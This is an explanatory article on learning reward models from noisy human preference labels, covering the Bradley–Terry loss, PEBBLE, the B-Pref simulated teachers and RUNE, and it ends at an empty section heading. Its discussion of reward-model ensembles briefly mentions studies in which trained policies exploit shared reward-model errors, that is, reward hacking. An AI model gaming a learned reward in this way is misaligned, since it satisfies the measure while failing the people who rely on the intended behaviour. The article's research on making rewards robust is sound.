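# Robust reward learning from noisy preference labels: RUNE, RIME and related methods

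## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what a wrong label does to it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to collect more reward over time. The reward is easy to write as a formula for some tasks, such as running forward fast, but nobody knows how to write one for many others, such as cleaning a table or giving a helpful answer to a question. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead of a formula. An annotator looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, a neural network called the reward model learns to give scores that agree with those choices, and the agent trains on the scores.

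Annotators make mistakes, and a wrong label looks just like a correct one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested standard algorithms on *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated annotators, and found that they often did badly once the annotator erred 10% of the time. Robust reward learning aims to train reward models well despite such errors. Some methods discard suspect labels, some reverse them, and some change the formula that the reward model minimises. They all start from the same basic procedure.

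### From clips to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the procedure its modern form, a loop of processes that run in parallel. The policy produces behaviour and trains on the reward model's current predictions. The software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips, called segments, from that behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls a tie or declines to compare. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and its updated rewards change the policy, which then produces new clips. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and with 700 of their labels the agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks.

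The reward model has to be trained on new labels as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

For language models, the two clips become two answers to a prompt, and the same method of scoring carries over. It needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over every step of segment $A$, and let $d = R(A) - R(B)$. Then

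$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The log-odds of choosing $A$ over $B$ equal $A$'s total reward minus $B$'s. If the totals are equal, the probability of choosing $A$ is 50%. A difference of 2.2 raises it to 90%, and a difference of 2.9 raises it to 95%. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable. With $y = 1$ for a label that favours $A$ and $y = 0$ for one that favours $B$, the cross-entropy loss on a pair is

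$$L = -\,y \log P(A \succ B) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big).$$

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some human inconsistency. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to it: every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. Annotators therefore disagree more often on close pairs than on obvious ones. The model does not account for accidental mislabels, which are as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one.

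### PEBBLE

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with on-policy algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. That is wasteful, but it is safe when the reward keeps changing. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a way to keep the old experience, and their algorithm became the base on which later work on robot control builds. It has three ingredients:

- **Exploration before any labels arrive.** An untrained agent flails about, and comparing two clips of flailing teaches very little. PEBBLE therefore spends its first 10,000 steps on a substitute reward, the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. The agent earns more for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips show a range of behaviour.
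- **Off-policy learning.** The agent stores its experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly, with an algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC).
- **Relabelling.** Each stored step carries the reward that an earlier version of the reward model gave it. After every update of the reward model, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer, so that the agent never trains on a mixture of old and new scores.

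The labels in the main experiments came from a scripted teacher, a program that compares segments using a reward function hidden from the agent. Segments lasted 50 steps in the locomotion tasks and 10 in the manipulation tasks. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method, given at least as many labels, did not match its own RL algorithm trained on the true reward. When Lee and colleagues added PEBBLE's components one at a time in a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, relabelling greatly improved performance, and the initial exploration improved it further.

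This teacher never erred. Had it done so, relabelling would have passed the consequences on, because a mistake that shifts the reward model also shifts the reward of everything in the buffer. (A later correction spreads just as widely.)

### The pull of one wrong label

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference $d$ is $P - y$. A label in favour of $A$ therefore pushes $d$ up with strength $1-P$, and a label in favour of $B$ pushes it down with strength $P$.

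Suppose $A$ is better and the model already gives it a 95% chance of winning. A correct label then pulls with strength 0.05 and a reversed one with strength 0.95, so it takes nineteen correct labels to balance one wrong one. At 99%, it takes ninety-nine. As the model improves, it therefore learns less from each correct label and is set back more by each wrong one.

Suppose a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favour $A$, and $P$ is the model's predicted probability of that preference. The average upward pull on the prediction is $q(1-P) - (1-q)P = q - P$, which is zero when $P = q$. The loss therefore drives the prediction towards the observed frequency, as it should when the labels reflect real preferences. When some labels are wrong, the model also fits the frequency of the errors. *CleanRM* (2026) states that when flip rates differ between items, the wrong-label term dominates the gradient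 where the rate is high, and the model memorises the corrupted feedback.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this problem by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which makes the predicted chance of a choice $0.05 + 0.9P$. A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a 5% flip rate. Under this assumption, a wrong label's gradient shrinks in size from 0.95 to 0.45 at $P = 0.95$, and from 0.99 to 0.15 at $P = 0.99$, because random answering can now explain a very surprising label. PEBBLE's published loss does not include this assumption.

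### When errors leave the order intact

Suppose that annotators choose $A$ with probability $p$, and that each label then gets reversed with the same probability $\varepsilon$ whatever the pair. A label in favour of $A$ arises either from a choice of $A$ that survives or from a choice of $B$ that flips:

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so whichever item won the majority before the flips still wins it afterwards, but by a smaller margin.

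| True probability | Flip rate | Observed probability | True log-odds | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 0.42 | 2.20 | −0.32 |

At $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the log-odds roughly halve. A reward model trained on unlimited data of this kind would understate how much better $A$ is, but it would still rank $A$ higher.

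Ranking actions correctly is enough for many purposes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward ranks all actions correctly, optimising it with a penalty for straying from the starting policy yields a better policy than the starting one. Sun and colleagues likewise argue that a reward model needs only to get the order right. However, improving on the starting policy is a modest guarantee, and the argument is weaker than it looks in two respects.

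One is that flips compress large gaps more than small ones, so scores stop adding up. Say that the true reward of $A$ exceeds that of $C$ by 4, that $E$ exceeds $C$ by 2, and that $B$ exceeds $E$ by 1.9. $A$ is then slightly better than $B$. With 20% flips and labels on only those three pairs, the fitted gaps are about 1.32, 0.99 and 0.95. $B$ ends up 1.94 above $C$, and comfortably above $A$. Every pair that an annotator compared has come out in the right order, and the pair that nobody compared has not. (The proof by Nishimori and colleagues assumes that every pair has some chance of being compared.)

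*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) points out that a distortion that keeps single rewards in order can still change the order of their sums. This matters more for robots than for chatbots, because a robot agent adds up rewards over many steps.

Suppose the 60% flip rate in the last row of the table applies to only one kind of pair, for example those where the better answer is short and plain and the worse one is long and confident. The probability that a label on such a pair favours the better item is $0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. Most labels then favour the worse item, and collecting more of them makes the model more certain of the wrong order. Yet if one pair in ten is of this kind and annotators label all the others perfectly, the flip rate of the whole dataset is just 6%.

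So we can't tell much from the average flip rate alone. Patterned errors can also do less harm than uniform ones, if they fall on pairs that hardly differ. Yu compared the two at the same rate of about 25%, on a simulated lunar lander, using a method that learns directly from comparisons without a reward model. Uniform flips cut the final return from 262 to 70, with wide variation between runs, while errors concentrated near ties left it at 258. Uniform flips at 25% halve the signal on every comparison, including the clear ones, which near-tie errors leave almost untouched. A second version of the method, with an extra network that estimates how good each state is, scored 259 even under uniform flips, so uniform flips don't always cause such a drop.

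### Why uniform flips still do damage

Uniform flips are still a concern in practice because the derivation showing that they preserve the order is about probabilities, while a real dataset has a limited number of labels.

In Yu's analysis, uniform flips multiply the expected signal by $1-2\varepsilon$ without reducing the scatter of individual labels. Restoring the original ratio of signal to scatter takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

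Repeated votes on each pair would average out the errors, but reward datasets seldom have them. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical reward dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. Errors can then average out only across different pairs, because the network tends to treat similar items alike. But the network can also memorize individual labels. Each of PEBBLE's reward models has three layers of 256 units, with more than a hundred thousand adjustable weights, and learns from at most 1,400 labels in the locomotion tasks. At a 10% flip rate, 140 of those 1,400 labels would be wrong, and the network has ample capacity to memorize them all.

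In a small experiment, Nishimori and colleagues measured the harm by training networks for a hundred epochs on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit carries the larger reward. With no flips, the standard logistic loss (the cross-entropy loss above) ranked 89.8% of test pairs correctly. This fell to 73.9% with 20% flips and to 58.3% with 40%, not far above chance. Even at 40% flips, each label is still more likely to be right than wrong, and the dataset still holds usable information about the order. Another loss, which limits how much any single label can contribute to the total, reached 70.8% on data with the same flip rate. Some of the damage must therefore come from how the network fits the labels, and not from a lack of information in them. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports the same steady decline for a Bradley–Terry reward model of language, down to chance at 50% flips, where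 $1-2\varepsilon$ is zero and the labels carry no information about the order.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier findings that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit the noise later. It adds that this is hard to exploit in robot control, because labels are few and the behaviour being compared keeps changing as the agent learns.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorisation on two datasets of human preferences over chatbot answers, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. They trained the same model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 of them, and compared the probability it gave to the human's choice when the pair was in the training data and when it wasn't. For the large majority of pairs, the probability was higher when the pair was included. Strong memorisation was rare and occurred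 largely in pairs where the human had a clear preference, which a good model should get right without having seen them. In the dataset that mixed answers from 21 chatbots, the reward models learned to associate certain chatbots' style with being preferred, and memorised the pairs that broke this pattern. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't plant any wrong labels, so this is only indirect evidence about noise, but in training a reversed label would be much like one of those exceptions.

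### Too few labels, inconsistent labels, consistent mistakes

A reward model's uncertainty about a pair can be epistemic or aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, because nobody has labelled anything like this pair, and more labels would resolve it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels themselves. If annotators favour $A$ 74% of the time, a hundred labels estimate that figure to within about four percentage points and ten thousand to within half a point, but the rate stays at 74% however many labels are collected.

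*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the border between randomness and missing knowledge depends on what one counts as knowledge. If a record showed which annotator gave each label, and one of them turned out to be answering at random, that would explain part of the apparent randomness.

If every annotator reverses a certain kind of pair every time, the labels are plentiful and agree perfectly, so epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are both close to zero even though the model is wrong. This matters for any method that treats uncertainty as a warning sign. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread between several networks and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread between annotators. Consistent mistakes violate its explicit assumption that some function of the two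 bounds the error in the reward.

The usual gauge of epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble, a handful of reward models trained for the same job. Christiano and colleagues gave each member its own random resample of the labels. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave all members the same labels but different random starting weights and different batches. For $K$ members with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the mean serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the disagreement:

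$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}.$$

PEBBLE's ensemble has three members. Their scores converge where labels are dense, because they all have to fit the same data, but differ where labels are sparse, because the members were initialized differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten language reward models in the same way on the same data, and they still disagreed about the same answers, partly because of limited data and the randomness of training. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so two members can agree on every comparison while one scores everything five points higher. This makes $u$ large without reflecting any real disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026) warns of this and adds a penalty term to the loss to prevent it.

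Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose which pairs to show the annotator, although on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. RUNE, a method from Liang and colleagues, adds disagreement to the reward as an exploration bonus, on the assumption that high disagreement marks behaviour for which the annotator has given few labels.

Disagreement among ensemble members can't reveal an error that they all share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of language reward models reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward errors, because members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage of training, but their shared errors could still be exploited. Adding members doesn't solve this problem. According to *Theoretical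 Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), an ensemble with a common bias converges on the policy that suits the biased average reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the errors specific to each judge, which disagreement tracks, from the common error, which it can't detect. In the example with the 60% flip rate, every member with enough labels would settle near 0.42, so the members would agree almost completely on the wrong order.

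## B-Pref: simulated teachers that make mistakes

To measure the harm that wrong labels do, an experimenter has to know which labels are wrong. Nobody can be certain of this with human annotators, who are also too slow to label new clips for every algorithm being tested. Lee and colleagues therefore built B-Pref around a scripted teacher, as in the PEBBLE experiments. PEBBLE's teacher never made mistakes, but B-Pref's has five settings that make its answers imperfect in controlled ways. The experimenter can still score the trained agent on the true reward.

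### The algorithm, line by line

The program takes two segments, $A$ and $B$, each $H$ steps long, and goes through four stages in a fixed order.

1. It adds up the true reward over each segment. If even the larger total falls below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it returns no label, like a person who sees nothing worth comparing in either clip.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it returns a tie, which enters the loss as $y = 0.5$.
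3. Otherwise it draws a choice at random, using the probability below.
4. With probability $\varepsilon$ it reverses that choice.

The probability in the third stage is a Bradley–Terry model with two extra parameters:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(A)-G(B))}}, \qquad G(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t(A).$$

The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. If $G(A)$ exceeds $G(B)$ by 2.2, the teacher picks $A$ 90% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 75% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0$ it picks at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity it always picks the segment with the larger total.

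The discount factor $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving more weight to the end of a clip. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the last step.

Because the reversal comes last, it never affects a tie or a skipped pair. The two thresholds apply to undiscounted totals, so $\gamma$ affects only which segment the teacher prefers.

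### Six teachers

Lee and colleagues built six teachers from this program. The Oracle annotates perfectly, and each of the others differs from it in one setting, so experimenters can see the effect of each fault separately.

| Teacher | Changed setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none ($\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$, thresholds 0) | always picks the larger total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
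| Mistake | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | reverses the Oracle's choice 10% of the time |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | gives no label when both segments are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | calls a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | judges mostly by the end of the clip |

(The paper's appendix prints $\varepsilon = 0$ for Mistake, which would make it a second Oracle. The main text has 0.1.)

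Tasks differ in the scale of their rewards, so a fixed threshold would be stricter in some tasks than in others. Lee and colleagues set it to 10% of the current agent's average return over the length of one segment. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent's average return is 400, it earns an average of 20 over a 50-step segment, and the threshold is 2. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the Skip teacher requires segments with higher returns.

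The Mistake teacher flips every label with the same probability. Stoc's errors fall mostly on close pairs, and their overall rate depends on the scale of the reward. If two segments differ in reward by 1, Stoc prefers the better one 73% of the time. If the same reward were multiplied by ten, the difference would be 10 and Stoc would almost never err. The 10% error rate that later papers quote from B-Pref therefore applies only to Mistake.

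The Myopic teacher's errors also follow a pattern, and it gives the same wrong answer every time it is given the same pair. It goes wrong when a clip starts well and ends badly, or the reverse. Such clips are presumably uncommon once a robot walks with a steady gait.

### The test and its results

An agent's score is its normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the agent trained on preferences}}{\text{average true return of an agent trained on the true reward}}.$$

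A score of 1 means that an agent trained on labels did as well as one trained with the reward formula. For manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues used the success rate in place of the return. They ran each algorithm ten times with each teacher on each task and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so that one lucky or failed run can't decide a comparison.

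B-Pref tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, a reimplementation of the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm called PPO. It used two locomotion tasks, in which a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot (Quadruped) learn to walk, and two manipulation tasks, in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. The agents received joint positions and similar measurements, not camera images, and the hidden reward gave credit at every step. Teachers gave up to 2,000 labels for locomotion and 20,000 for manipulation, so a Mistake teacher could reverse about 200 locomotion labels and 2,000 manipulation labels.

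PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, by a wide margin in manipulation. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues leave Myopic out of this summary. Other algorithms also had large drops in later tests. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which proposes a method that avoids fitting pairwise rankings, reports that some rival methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as the error rate rose from 0 to 20%.

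I find the result for Stoc more informative than the one for Mistake.

The Stoc teacher answers as the Bradley–Terry loss assumes an annotator will, so with unlimited labels the loss would in principle recover the true differences in reward. The poor results with Stoc must therefore come from the limited number of labels and the way the network fits them, not from a wrong assumption about the annotator.

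On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle, even though the Oracle answers every query. Lee and colleagues don't test why, but the loss suggests a reason. The Oracle labels even a tiny difference as a full preference, and training on that label always pushes the two scores further apart, however far apart they already are. A tie label pulls the scores together only until they are equal. With the Skip teacher, the reward model doesn't have to learn fine distinctions between two kinds of failure.

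Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels, which replaces each label $y$ with $0.9y + 0.05$. A footnote calls it ineffective, and the appendix describes its gains as marginal. They tested it only on the walker with the Mistake teacher, using 500 labels and five runs. One might expect little benefit, because when the model is 95% confident in the correct answer, smoothing lowers the pull of a reversed label only from 0.95 to 0.90. Lee and colleagues cite the 2017 work as their model for smoothing, but that work's allowance for random answers lowers the same pull to 0.45, so the failure of smoothing is weak evidence against the older correction.

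### Which pairs to label

B-Pref also compared ways of choosing the pairs that the teacher sees. It tested random choice and two measures of uncertainty: disagreement, which is the variance of the ensemble's predicted preferences, and entropy, which is highest when a single model's prediction is close to 50%. It also tested coverage, which spreads the queries over dissimilar segments, and combinations of coverage with each measure of uncertainty. Disagreement and entropy performed best. Coverage did no better than random choice and made selection slower.

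The comparison used only PEBBLE on Quadruped, and Lee and colleagues' discussion of it names only the Equal teacher, which never reverses a label. With 2,000 queries to that teacher, the uncertainty measures produced more ties than the other schemes but still led to higher returns. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) cites B-Pref's comparison as its reason for using disagreement sampling in all its experiments.

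Whether choosing uncertain pairs still helps when some labels are wrong should depend on the kind of error. Under uniform flips, an uncertain pair is no more likely than any other to get a wrong label. With a teacher like Stoc, uncertain pairs tend to be those whose segments have similar returns. The teacher's answers on these pairs are nearly random, so choosing them would use the query budget on the least reliable labels.

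Papers also sometimes use the same name for different teachers. The Skip teacher in the 2024 paper discards 10% of pairs at random, whereas B-Pref's discards pairs in which neither segment is good, so a result for one is only weak evidence about the other.

### How human labels compare

B-Pref doesn't support its 10% flip rate with measurements of human labelling. Some early evidence comes from Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on seven Atari games with either human or synthetic labels. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. If uniform flips alone caused this gap, Yu's rule for the number of extra labels would put the flip rate near 11%. But Christiano and colleagues also suspected that part of the gap came from inconsistency between contractors and from an uneven pace of labelling, which concentrated the labels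 on narrow stretches of play.

Other papers report higher figures. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* puts the usual rate of disagreement between human labellers at around 25%. Even if every pair had one right answer, 25% disagreement would not mean 25% errors, because two annotators who each reversed 15% of their labels independently would disagree about that often. Cheng and colleagues found an error rate of nearly 40% among student annotators.

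Measuring a teacher's error rate requires a standard for correct labels, and in robot control that standard is usually the task's reward formula. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared their own labels as robotics experts with those of a scripted teacher that follows the formula. The two often disagreed on every task. In one example, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, the human considered the direction the robot was heading and gave the correct label, while the scripted teacher did not. Using the formula as the standard would wrongly count the human's label as the mistake.

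Human labels aren't always harder to learn from than scripted ones. Kim and colleagues found that standard reward models did worse with human labels on some easy tasks, but *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one combination of methods did much worse with scripted labels. It concludes that the two kinds of labels aren't interchangeable.

### A rate above 50%

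In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how often human labels contradicted the task reward in two datasets for Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target orientation. They found that 60% of labels did so in one dataset (pen-human) and 55% in the other (pen-cloned). They call the labels exceptionally noisy and say this limited their method's performance.

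Random slips can't produce such rates, except by chance in a small sample. An annotator who ignores the clips and tosses a coin contradicts the reward half the time, and any attention to what the reward measures brings the rate below that. To stay above 50%, annotators must be responding to something that runs against the reward. They might, for example, prefer a clip in which the pen is turning steadily towards the target, while the formula favours one in which it happens to lie closer. (A mix-up over which clip was which would have the same effect.)

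Chance and the treatment of ties could both weaken this reading. With 100 labels, coin tosses would reach 55% contradictions about 18% of the time and 60% about 3% of the time, though both would be very unlikely with 1,000 labels. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties. If a fifth of the labels were ties and counted as contradictions, coin tosses on the rest would give 60% contradictions on average.

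Agents trained on these labels also perform better than we would expect if most of the labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, and a rival method scored 76.3 and 75.1. These scores are measured by the same task reward that the labels supposedly contradict. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues flipped labels at random on Quadruped, every preference-based method they tested performed worse as the share of flipped labels neared 50%. The Pen scores don't prove that the labels are good, because an agent that learns from recorded behaviour can do fairly well even with a poor reward, and Yang and colleagues' training for this task includes a term for imitating that behaviour.

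### The estimate for HH-RLHF

Language datasets have no reward formula to check labels against, so Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a statistical check in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabelled data, on HH-RLHF, a large collection of human choices between chatbot answers. Cleanlab flags examples where a model's predicted probabilities confidently favour a different label from the one given. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 38.97%.

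The 38.97% is best taken as the rate at which labels disagreed with a particular model's predictions, and it probably overstates the rate of wrong comparisons. In Pan and colleagues' set-up, a sample is a prompt with a single answer. When a good answer loses to a better one, or a bad answer beats a worse one, the label would contradict the prediction of a model that sees each answer alone, even though the annotator compared the answers correctly. The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, for which Pan and colleagues used ratings of single answers.

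Annotators can also disagree without making mistakes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 users who weigh qualities such as stability, direction and speed differently. One user may approve of a fast, lurching run that another rejects. The researchers also injected errors of B-Pref's five kinds, which altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Even with no injected errors, sorting the users into three or five groups, each with its own reward model, satisfied them better than training a single model on everyone's labels.

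## RUNE: exploring where reward models disagree

PEBBLE can use disagreement among its reward models to choose which clips the teacher compares, but it can only choose from clips the agent has already produced. If a robot arm has never touched the drawer handle, no query can be about touching it. RUNE (Reward UNcertainty for Exploration) uses disagreement earlier, to influence what the agent does. Liang and colleagues reasoned that an agent drawn to behaviour on which the models disagree will fill its buffer with clips worth asking the teacher about.

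RUNE addresses a shortage of labels. It's less clear how it should help when labels are wrong, and Liang and colleagues ran all their experiments with a teacher that never makes mistakes.

### The algorithm

RUNE keeps almost all of PEBBLE and changes the reward that the agent trains on.

1. The agent explores for 9,000 steps without labels, as in PEBBLE.
2. At regular intervals the program picks pairs of 50-step segments by ensemble disagreement, and the teacher labels them.
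3. Three reward models train on these labels, each from its own random weights and in its own random batches. A tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1.
4. The program goes through the whole buffer and stores two numbers for every step, the mean $\bar r$ of the three scores and their standard deviation $u$.
5. The agent trains on a weighted sum of the two and goes on acting until the next round of labels.

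The weighted sum is

$$r_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, u(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t, \qquad \beta_0 = 0.05.$$

Suppose the three models score an action 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so at the start of training the total reward is $0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.515$. Another action, which all three models score 0.51, gets no bonus. Ignoring later rewards, PEBBLE would rank the second action higher, while RUNE ranks the first higher. Once $\beta$ has halved, the first action's total falls to 0.5075, and RUNE also ranks the second higher. New labels can have the same effect sooner. If they move the first action's scores to 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42, its total is at most 0.401.

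The standard deviation of three scores between −1 and 1 can't exceed about 1.15, so the bonus can't exceed 0.058 per step. It can change which of two actions ranks higher only when the models' average scores for them are close.

The weight $\beta$ halves every $\ln 2 / (-\ln(1-\rho))$ training steps. Liang and colleagues tried three values of $\rho$:

| ρ | Steps until the weight halves | Left after 10,000 steps | Left after 100,000 steps |
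|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.005% | practically nothing |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001 | 69,314 | 90% | 37% |

The paper lists an "interaction time" of 10,000 steps, which is apparently the gap between rounds of labels. If so, at $\rho = 0.001$ the bonus is nearly zero by the second round, and RUNE is then nearly identical to PEBBLE. The bonus also shrinks even if $\beta$ stays constant, because the models' scores converge as labels accumulate.

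RUNE requires little extra computation. The reward models don't change between rounds of labels, so the two stored numbers stay valid until the next round, and the program multiplies in the current $\beta$ when the agent samples a batch. RUNE needs no networks beyond the three that PEBBLE already has.

### Results with an error-free teacher

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a suite of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with five runs per setting. The scripted teacher behaved like B-Pref's Oracle. Two of the four researchers had also worked on B-Pref, and the team built on its code, but they did not test RUNE with any of B-Pref's imperfect teachers.

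They compared RUNE with three other exploration bonuses, each added to PEBBLE:

- **State entropy** pays the agent for being far from its $k$-th nearest neighbour among 512 states drawn from the buffer. PEBBLE uses a similar reward, but only before the first labels.
- **ICM** trains one network to predict the next state and pays the agent for the size of the prediction error.
- **Disagreement** trains five such networks and pays for the variance of their predictions. It comes from Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*.

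None of these bonuses depends on the labels. They are all small for a state that the agent has visited many times and whose consequences are predictable, but RUNE may still give that state a bonus if the labels leave its reward uncertain.

All three bonuses made PEBBLE learn faster on various tasks, but RUNE learned faster than any of them on every task in the comparison. All four methods used the same $\beta_0$ and choice of $\rho$, so RUNE had no tuning advantage.

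Liang and colleagues then varied the number of labels. They also added RUNE to PrefPPO, the on-policy algorithm from B-Pref. These are some of the final success rates, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Task | Labels | Base algorithm | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | PEBBLE | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | PEBBLE | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
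| Door Unlock | 2,500 | PEBBLE | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | PEBBLE | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | PEBBLE | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | PrefPPO | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | PrefPPO | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

On Button Press, RUNE with 10,000 labels did slightly better than PrefPPO alone with 20,000.

The spreads are wide enough that any single row is uncertain evidence. The gain on Sweep Into at 10,000 labels probably reflects the outcome of one run, since four complete successes and one complete failure give exactly a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Even if each run had a one-in-five chance of failing, five runs in a row would succeed about a third of the time. The gain on Button Press at 20,000 labels is well under twice its standard error.

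The rows are more convincing taken together. RUNE's average was higher in twelve of the paper's fourteen comparisons and equal in the other two. However, Liang and colleagues tuned $\rho$ and reported the best results, while plain PEBBLE has no $\rho$ to tune. One of the three settings of $\rho$ also nearly removes the bonus, so the best of the three would seldom fall behind PEBBLE even if the other two hurt performance.

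RUNE learned about equally fast on Door Open with three, five or seven reward models. When Liang and colleagues cut the queries per round from 50 to 10 on Window Close, PEBBLE's final success rate dropped sharply, but RUNE's did not.

The paper calls RUNE "robust" in reference to these results. It uses the word for robustness to the number of labels and the size of the ensemble, never for robustness to wrong labels.

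### Measuring the learned reward directly

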